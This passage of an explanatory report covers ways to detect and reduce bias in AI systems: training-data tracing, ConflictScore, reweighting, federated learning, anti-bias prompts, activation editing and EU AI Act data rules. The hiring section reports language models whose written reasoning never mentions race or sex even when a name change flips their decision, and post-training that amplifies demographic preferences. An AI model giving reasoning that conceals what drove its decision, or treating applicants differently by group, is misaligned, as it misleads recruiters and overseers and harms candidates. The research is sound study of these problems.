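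The weakness of these studies is that real people differ in ways the researchers may not see. Comparing how approved borrowers repay, for example, can mislead even when a lender treats everyone alike. If it approves anyone with a default risk below 9%, approved borrowers might have an average risk of 3% in one group and 6% in another. The second group's higher default rate would not show that the lender had held it to a lower standard. Blattner and Nelson therefore looked at borrowers who only just qualified.

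Paired tests and outcome studies are most useful together. A paired test can establish that a system's output changes with a person's group, and outcome data can show whether that difference remains after human review and how many people it affects.

### Tracing an effect to training data

Each method of tracing bias covers only part of the chain from source to decision:

| Method | Link it tests | What it leaves open |
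|---|---|---|
| Search training text for copied passages | From source to training data | Whether the text changed the model |
| Test for memorised passages | From training data to model | Whether the text affects other answers |
| Train with and without a source | From training data to answers | Whether a larger model would respond in the same way |
| Compare languages | From the language of a question to the answer | Which difference between the languages matters |
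| Estimate label error by group | From people's true condition to their records | How much the error changes decisions |

Waight and colleagues used the first four methods to study state media. They could search an open dataset for copied text, but this misses paraphrases and so can underestimate a source's influence.

A memorisation test is convincing only if the model was unlikely to guess the passage. If a model has a 50% chance of guessing each of the next ten words, it will complete all ten about once in 1,000 attempts. If the phrase is an official slogan and the chance is 90% per word, the model will complete it 35% of the time without having been trained on that exact passage. Testers therefore need to compare the result with results for phrases that are equally easy to guess. Failing to complete a passage does not prove that it was missing from the training data, because models memorise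 only some of the text they are trained on.

Training a model with and without a source gives the strongest evidence that the source causes an unfair effect, provided the replacement text is similar in topic, length and language. But this method can underestimate the effect of a source whose claims also appear elsewhere in the training data. If ten websites carry the same government script, removing one may change nothing, although removing all ten would change the model's decisions.

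Comparing languages is easier, but the results are harder to interpret. *Lost in Translation* (Kumar, 2026) tested ten open models for stereotypes in eight languages. In all 70 comparisons with English, the average stereotype score was lower in the other language. Poor translation explained only part of the drop, because the score fell nearly as much with faithful translations. But individual items were as far from neutral as in English.

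An average can hide bias on individual items. Suppose 50% is neutral and, in English, a model chooses the stereotyped sentence 80% of the time on one item and 60% on another. In a second language, the figures are 90% and 10%. The average falls from 70% to 50%, which looks neutral, although the model has moved further from neutral on both items. Kumar also reworded the English questions to see how much scores changed without a change of language. For Hindi, Korean and Swahili, the drop was clearly larger than rewording could explain.

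For predictive models, the equivalent of searching the text is checking the labels. A hospital could give a reliable test to a random sample from each group, including people with no recorded diagnosis. Rearranging the label-error formula, with m as the missed rate and f as the false-alarm rate, gives the true base rate:

(recorded base rate − f) / (1 − m − f)

Suppose records show an illness in 27% of group A and 18% of group B. None of these diagnoses is false, but doctors missed 10% of ill people in group A and 40% in group B. The true base rate is 30% in both groups. The apparent difference came entirely from the missed diagnoses, and so did any conflict between fairness measures that depended on that difference.

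These estimates can be imprecise. If the hospital found 100 ill people in group B and 40 of them had no diagnosis, the true missed rate could plausibly be from 30% to 50%, which would put the base rate between 26% and 36%. The hospital would also have to test more than 300 people to find those 100. This method doesn't work where no reliable test exists, as with many judgements of job performance.

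### Measuring how models handle conflicting evidence

A model may also hide a disagreement between its sources. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, developed a measure of this for answers based on a set of documents. One language model splits an answer into individual claims, then labels each document as supporting a claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it. There are two scores, and lower is better for both:

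- ConflictScore-Count is the share of claims that at least one document supports and at least one contradicts.
- ConflictScore-Ratio is the number of contradicting documents divided by all supporting and contradicting documents, averaged over the claims.

If three documents support a claim and one contradicts it, the claim counts as conflicted and has a ratio of 0.25. An answer that describes the disagreement can have lower scores, because a document that supports only part of a claim counts as support. A claim that every document contradicts has the worst possible ratio, 1, but does not count as conflicted, because no document supports it.

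The method correctly identified whether documents conflicted in 93% of 2,293 test cases. The researchers then had three models write reports on 100 disputed subjects, and roughly half the claims were conflicted. Telling the models to hedge and acknowledge disagreement helped little. For GPT-5.4-Mini, the share of conflicted claims fell only from 0.513 to 0.504. This may be partly because the method can split a statement like "one source claims X, another claims Y" into two claims and count both as conflicted, even though the report may be balanced.

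Telling Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite which of its claims were disputed raised its accuracy on a multiple-choice test of truthfulness from 84.9% to 89.0%, compared with 86.8% when it received only a general instruction to weigh the evidence. But this method can also make a model abandon a correct answer. One model correctly said that chewing gum is legal in Singapore, then changed its answer because several documents wrongly said otherwise.

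ConflictScore treats all documents as equally reliable, so a conspiracy website counts as much as a medical guideline. It also compares answers only with the supplied documents, so it could show that a chatbot ignored a disagreement between two clinical guidelines, but not that contradictory training data had caused a biased decision.

### What outsiders cannot test

When a developer keeps its training data secret, outsiders cannot search it or retrain the model without a suspected source. They can still test the model for memorised passages and compare its answers across languages, but neither method shows how much of the data came from a source or what the developer filtered out. Experiments on open models can show that an effect is possible, but not that it happened in a particular commercial system. A developer could help by letting researchers search its data without making it public.

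Access to the system itself can be just as limited. Narayanan knows of no hiring-software company that has let independent auditors check whether its product predicts job performance, although many of these companies advertise that they have passed bias audits.

An organisation that does not record group membership has to guess people's groups to calculate the four fairness measures, as lenders do from names and addresses. These guesses usually make the gaps between groups look smaller than they are. If two groups are the same size and a random 20% of the guesses are wrong, a true difference of 10 percentage points in approval rates will appear as 6. If the mistakes are not random, for example because the method identifies Black applicants mainly when they live in segregated neighbourhoods, the estimate could be too high or too low.

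## How unfair effects are reduced, and at what cost

A remedy has to address the cause of an unfair effect. Training a health system's algorithm to predict illness instead of cost helped it find more sick Black patients. Adding more records labeled by cost would have repeated the error.

| Fault | Remedy | What the remedy leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| The label measures the wrong thing | Choose or collect a better label | Often nobody has recorded one |
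| Records miss more cases in one group | Correct for the missed cases | The size of the correction is uncertain |
| The data covers too few people or places | Collect more data, or train across sites | New records can share the old prejudice |
| One institution supplied much of the text | Filter or mark its text | Deleted criticism stays missing |
| Experts or sources disagree | Keep every version, with its source and date | Someone still has to decide |
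| A finished model reacts to race or sex | Remove the clue or edit the model | Other clues remain |

### Correcting labels

A hospital that has estimated each group's missed rate, m, and false-alarm rate, f, can use them to correct individual scores:

true probability = (score − f) / (1 − m − f)

In the earlier example of missed diagnoses, two equally ill patients scored 45% (group A) and 30% (group B). The correction divides these scores by 0.9 and 0.6 respectively, which raises both to 50%.

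Any error in the missed rate carries over into the corrected score. If the rate in group B could plausibly be from 30% to 50%, the second patient's true probability could be from 43% to 60%. If doctors mostly miss mild cases, the formula will also raise the scores of severe cases too much and those of mild cases too little.

### Filtering text and keeping disagreement visible

Blocking government websites would leave most state-scripted news in a language model's training data, because so many other sites copy it. Filtering out pages with copied wording would catch more, but it would also remove articles that quote a government to criticise it. Neither method can restore criticism that censors deleted.

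Another option is to keep the text and label each document with its publisher, country and date, so the model can learn who made a claim and when. This might reduce political slant, but that is conjecture. It could even increase it, because the models that Schuster and colleagues tested favored claims from government agencies over those from any other source.

Developers of predictive models can preserve disagreement among experts by keeping each expert's label instead of the majority's choice. A hospital can then send the kinds of case that divide experts to a second doctor, though this takes more staff time. An organisation using a language model can supply the relevant source in the prompt. Researchers improved medical advice this way by including the right regional guideline.

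### Reweighting records

Reweighting makes some training records count more than others, so that group and label are no longer linked. *ABCinML* (2022) gives the weight as the expected frequency divided by the observed one:

w(group, label) = P(group) × P(label) / P(group, label)

Suppose 100 records contain 60 people from group A and 40 from group B, and half of all the labels are positive:

| | Records | Expected records | Weight | Weighted total |
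|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, positive | 40 | 30 | 0.75 | 30 |
| A, negative | 20 | 30 | 1.5 | 30 |
| B, positive | 10 | 20 | 2 | 20 |
| B, negative | 30 | 20 | 0.67 | 20 |

Before weighting, 67% of group A and 25% of group B have a positive label, and after weighting both figures are 50%. According to *Through the Data Management Lens* (2021), the aim is for a model trained on the weighted data to select both groups at about the same rate. The method changes no labels, but *BiMi Sheets* (2025) notes that it helps only if the model can use the weights.

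Reweighting can correct an injustice if the groups would have had equal rates of positive labels under fair treatment. For example, a positive label might mean "hired", and past managers might have rejected equally good candidates from group B.

If the difference between the groups is real, reweighting distorts the model's risk estimates. Suppose a positive label means "ill", the records are accurate, and the model can infer a patient's group. The weights multiply the odds of illness by 0.5 in group A and by 3 in group B. A patient from group A with a true risk of 60% gets a score of 43%, and one from group B with a true risk of 30% gets 56%. A clinic that treated everyone who scored above 50% would treat the patient who is less likely to be ill and turn away the one who is more likely to be.

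Reweighted data can still contain mistakes even if the records are unfair to group B. If doctors had missed 10 ill people in that group, its true rate would be 50%, the rate reweighting gives. But reweighting would also lower group A's rate from a correct 67% to 50%, because it keeps the overall share of positive labels fixed. It also cannot identify the 10 missed people, since it only gives more weight to those whom doctors did diagnose, who may have had different symptoms.

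Balanced data does not guarantee a fair model. *Discrimination and Class Imbalance Aware Online Naive Bayes* (2022) cites a proof that a model can discriminate even when its training data is unbiased, because the algorithm can introduce its own bias.

### Federated learning

Federated learning lets hospitals or banks train a shared model without exchanging records. A typical version has five steps:

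1. A central server sends every hospital the same untrained model.
2. Each hospital trains its copy on its own patients.
3. Each hospital sends the parameters of its copy, but no patient records, to a server.
4. The server averages the parameters.
5. The hospitals download the average and train again, until the model stops improving.

The usual average gives each hospital a weight in proportion to its number of patients, n:

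shared parameter = (n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + … + n_K w_K) / (n₁ + n₂ + … + n_K)

If hospitals with 1,000, 600 and 400 patients arrive at values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 for a parameter, the shared value is 0.43.

Choudhury, Volmer and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Privacy-Preserving Health Care Analytics and Implementation of the Personal Health Train*, connected 12 hospitals in eight countries this way. They used scans from 1,606 patients to train a model to outline lung tumours, and scans from another 472 to test it. The hospitals trained in two groups, one for 64 rounds and the other for 26. Neither group's model improved significantly after round 26. Each round took about 40 minutes of computing at the hospitals, and the hospital with the slowest internet connection delayed the others. The trial showed that the system works across borders, but the model still needed refinement before doctors could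 rely on it.

Jackson, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Learning Performance Depends on Site Variation in Global HIV Data Consortia*, measured the benefit. They used records of 22,234 people with HIV from six clinics in Brazil, Chile, Haiti, Honduras and Mexico. The records were already in one place, so the team simulated the federation and could compare it with ordinary training on the pooled data. These are the AUROCs for the best version of each method:

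| Prediction | Each clinic alone | Federated | Pooled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death within 1 year | 0.747 | 0.758 | 0.762 |
| Death within 3 years | 0.736 | 0.744 | 0.743 |
| Tuberculosis within 1 year | 0.831 | 0.844 | 0.848 |
| AIDS-related cancer within 1 year | 0.765 | 0.784 | 0.779 |

Federated training was about as good as pooling the data, but it improved only slightly on training alone, by 0.008 to 0.019. The Haitian clinic, with 13,456 patients, gained almost nothing, while the much smaller clinics in Mexico and Honduras gained more. *Federated learning for COVID-19 mortality prediction in a multicentric sample* (Wichmann, Bigoto and Chiavegatto Filho, 2025) found a similar pattern in 21 Brazilian hospitals, where the gains were concentrated in those with fewer than 500 patients. Federated learning therefore mainly helps places with too little data of their own.

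There is less evidence in finance. Swift (2025), the international payments network, ran trials with 13 banks and reported that a federated model was twice as effective at finding known frauds as a model trained on one bank's data. The trials used ten million artificial transactions, and detecting fraud is a different task from deciding who gets a loan.

### Why averaging does not settle differences in practice

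Federated learning overcomes legal barriers to sharing records, but it cannot resolve contradictions in the records. In the earlier example, two hospitals admit 80% and 20% of identical patients to intensive care. If each hospital trains its own copy of a simple model, the copies learn log-odds of admission of 1.39 and −1.39. With equal numbers of patients, these average to 0, or a 50% chance of admission, which is the same error that pooling the records produced.

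Conflicting units can do more damage. Suppose one hospital records blood glucose in millimoles per litre and its model learns a weight of 0.36. The model at a hospital that uses milligrams per decilitre will learn a weight of about 0.02 for the same effect. Averaging the two gives 0.19, which roughly halves the effect of glucose at the first hospital and makes it more than nine times too strong at the second. The mistake may be harder to notice because nobody can look at both sets of records. Hospitals therefore have to agree on units and definitions before training starts. Choudhury and colleagues gave every hospital the same rules for choosing patients and preparing scans.

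Jackson and colleagues tested the effect of differences between sites by dividing Brazilian patients into artificial clinics. As the clinics became less alike, the federated models got worse, and when the differences were very large, each clinic did better training its own model.

Federated learning still carries some privacy risk, since an attacker can sometimes reconstruct training data from a model's parameters. Choudhury and colleagues reduced this risk by averaging the parameters on a separate server that even the researchers could not access.

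### Adjusting a model to local outcomes

A common way to recalibrate an imported or shared model fits two numbers, a and b, to local outcomes:

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

The first number, a, shifts every score in the same direction. For the earlier disease with base rates of 10% and 2%, b is 1 and a is −1.69, which gives the same correction as multiplying the odds. The second number, b, corrects scores that are too extreme. If b is 0.5 and a is 0, a score of 90% becomes 75% and 10% becomes 25%.

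With few local patients, chance can distort both numbers. Even if a model is perfectly calibrated, 100 patients who each score 20% will often produce from 12 to 28 cases. Recalibration also keeps patients in the same order, so it cannot fix a bad ranking. Jackson and colleagues used fine-tuning, a stronger method that continues training the whole model on local records. It often improved the federated models, though not for every prediction.

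Both methods copy any fault in the local records. Suppose an imported model correctly gives a patient a 50% chance of illness, but local doctors miss 40% of cases in that patient's group. Recalibrating the model separately for that group would lower the score to 30%. The new score would be wrong, but it would appear correct when checked against the hospital's own records.

### Fairness constraints and group-specific cut-offs

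A developer can also build a fairness measure into training:

total penalty = prediction error + λ × gap between groups

Developers can add a penalty to training for the gap between groups in selection rates or error rates, with a weight, λ, that sets its strength. When λ is zero, training does not penalise the gap. A higher λ allows more errors in exchange for a smaller gap. The developer has to choose which gap to penalise, because the measures usually conflict when base rates differ between groups.

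This loss of accuracy can be misleading if the labels are biased. An auditor who measured accuracy by how well predictions matched cost would have counted the health system's switch to a better label as a loss of accuracy.

Setting a different cut-off for each group changes decisions without retraining the model. In the example with missed diagnoses, a clinic that wants to treat everyone with a true risk of at least 50% could use cut-offs of 45% for group A and 30% for group B. Equally ill patients would then get the same treatment. But if the scores were already accurate, these cut-offs would treat a group B patient with a 30% risk and refuse a group A patient with a 44% risk.

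Setting a different cut-off for each group requires using each person's group in the decision, which can be illegal. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 bans different cut-off scores by race or sex on employment tests. A lender that used a different cut-off for each race could face a claim of disparate treatment, even if it meant to correct a biased score.

Reweighting and fairness constraints use group membership only during training, so they are probably easier to defend legally. A rejected applicant could still argue that the developer designed the model around race. Better labels and more detailed credit files carry less of this risk because they improve the information about each person without applying a different rule to each group.

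### Anti-bias prompts in hiring

Telling a language model to ignore race or sex takes almost no money or effort, but it had mixed results in the mortgage tests. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested such instructions in hiring. They took 111 real résumés for information technology jobs, changed the names to suggest a Black or White man or woman, and asked models whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions, ranging from a short reminder about the law to a detailed statement of fair hiring principles.

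Karvonen and Marks found that with simple prompts, the gap between Black and White candidates in four open models was about 2 percentage points or less. They then added details a real employer might include, such as a company's name, location and culture. With details about Meta, the gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black over White candidates and women over men.

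Phrases about diversity in Meta's description might have caused the gap, but removing them made little difference. Asking the three commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The models' written reasoning never mentioned race or sex, even for 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the name changed, so a recruiter who read it would not have noticed the bias.

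The gaps appeared even though all the main comparisons used anti-bias instructions. These comparisons do not show whether the gaps would have been larger without the instructions.

Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, did compare prompts with and without instructions. They wrote 65 yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, each in eight versions that varied race and gender. They then compared each answer with the one the same model gave when the prompt mentioned neither. The table gives the average difference in log-odds:

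| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you did not know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |

A difference of 1.34 would raise a 50% chance of "yes" to 79%. The instructions mostly narrowed the average gaps between groups, but they moved individual answers further from the answers the model would have given without the information. An employer who checked only the average gap would think the instructions had helped.

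Removing the information worked better. Christian and Mazor let the models send a version of the case without race and gender to a fresh copy of themselves. But even when told to ignore these details, the models used this option in less than a third of cases, and they sometimes left in words such as "she". An employer could remove the details itself before giving the application to the model. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) points out that this is one of the few options for customers of commercial models, because they cannot change the model. But proxies would remain, such as the languages that revealed ethnicity in the anonymised résumés Tan and colleagues tested.

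### Editing a model's internal representations

Karvonen and Marks also tried to remove the information inside the model. As a model processes text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers ran each model on short invented cases that differed in race or gender and averaged the activations for each group. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, u, that tracks the attribute. While the model read a résumé, they changed each list of activations, v, as follows:

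new v = v − (v · u − b) × u

Here v · u measures how far the activations lie along that direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups. If Black names average 3 on this measure and White names average 1, the edit moves every résumé to 2 and leaves everything unrelated to u unchanged.

The edit reduced the gaps in the four open models to less than 2.5 points in every test and usually to less than 1. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership of an alumni group at a historically Black or mostly White college, although the researchers had found the direction using other clues. The edit also lowered scores on a general knowledge test, by 0.1 percentage points for Mistral Small 24B and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. Average interview rates in settings without bias changed by at most 1.8 points, but this does not establish that the edited models still chose the best candidates.

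Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, used the same hiring task to look for hidden bias in three smaller models, but did not test the edit. They found that a person's race, gender or income could change a model's internal estimate of that person's expertise even when its answers showed no gap. Changing this estimate directly also changed hiring decisions. Lowering it, for example, cut Llama-3-8B's hiring rate from 95% to 41%. A model that passes a test of its answers could therefore still become biased in another setting, though the study does not show how often that happens.

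Editing can also increase bias or reduce accuracy. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran, 2026) tested a related method on a model that predicted urinary infections in children and reoffending by defendants. It measured how much changing a person's recorded race changed the prediction. The edit reduced this effect by 2 to 15 percentage points in seven of eight tests, but increased it by 17 points in the other. Accuracy fell by as much as 5.5 points.

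The editing mainly reduced the direct effect of recorded race. Effects that passed through related features, such as a defendant's criminal record, stayed the same or grew slightly in several tests. This kind of editing may therefore do little about proxies in predictive models, although it worked on college clues in language models. A hospital or employer would need to test an edited model on its own cases.

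### When a correction goes too far

The gaps in favour of Black and female candidates suggest that attempts to remove bias can create a new one. Earlier audits tested only finished models, so they could not show whether post-training was responsible. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) compared ten models before and after post-training, as part of a test of 29 models on invented candidates for 177 occupations.

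Post-trained models selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, Black candidates 8% more often than White ones, and disabled candidates 6% less often than candidates without a disability. The models without post-training showed the same biases, but much more weakly. This supports Gao and colleagues' suggestion that post-training produced the preference for Black candidates, but not their idea that pretraining had taught models to favour White ones.

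Wang and colleagues report that post-training multiplied the advantage for women and Black candidates by about five and the penalty for disabled candidates by two and a half. Part of the reason is that models barely responded to anything in a candidate's profile before post-training. The weight they gave to qualifications also more than tripled. Relative to that weight, the effect of race and gender grew somewhat, while the effect of disability shrank.

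The researchers suggest that disabled people fared worse because they appear less often in post-training data. In the safety examples used to train the open model Olmo 3, texts arguing for disabled people's equality were 34% rarer than those about gender and 40% rarer than those about race. The researchers did not retrain the model with more such examples, so this cause is unproven.

Human employers still discriminate more against disabled people, giving them 41% fewer positive responses in the experiments Wang and colleagues reviewed. But a company that replaced a recruiter with one of these models could exchange one bias for another. US employment law protects White and male applicants too, so favouring Black or female candidates with identical qualifications is also a legal risk.

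### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for the training data of high-risk systems, which include software that screens job applicants or assesses people's creditworthiness, as well as AI in many medical devices. Article 10 requires developers to consider what their data is supposed to measure, which should lead them to question labels such as cost. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Developers must also look for biases that could harm people's health, safety or rights, and try to prevent them.

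The Act also addresses data confined to one country. Developers must take account of where people will use the system, as far as its purpose requires. A company that sold a US-trained sepsis model to Polish hospitals would therefore have to consider whether American records suit Polish patients and practices. The Act does not explicitly require the company to use Polish data.

Checking for bias often requires sensitive information, such as ethnicity or health, which EU privacy law generally bans organisations from processing without a specific justification. The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, allowed developers of high-risk systems to use sensitive data to find and correct bias if other data, including artificial or anonymised data, would not work. They had to restrict access to the sensitive data and delete it afterwards. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), amendments known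 as the Digital Omnibus have extended this permission. The risk to privacy remains, because people still have to trust an organisation not to misuse or lose their information.

The amendments also delayed the rules for high-risk systems. According to Cooley, the amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, less than a week before many of those rules were due to apply. The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act*, updated in October 2026, lists the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

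The delay occurred partly because the technical standards were not ready. By October 2026, European standards bodies had published only one, on quality management, so developers still lack an agreed test of whether their data is representative enough. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act's demands on high-risk systems are excessive and that the amendments only postponed them.

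The data rules will be hardest to apply to products built on another company's language model. A firm that sells such a product to employers usually cannot inspect the pretraining text, so it can do little more than test how the finished system treats applicants.
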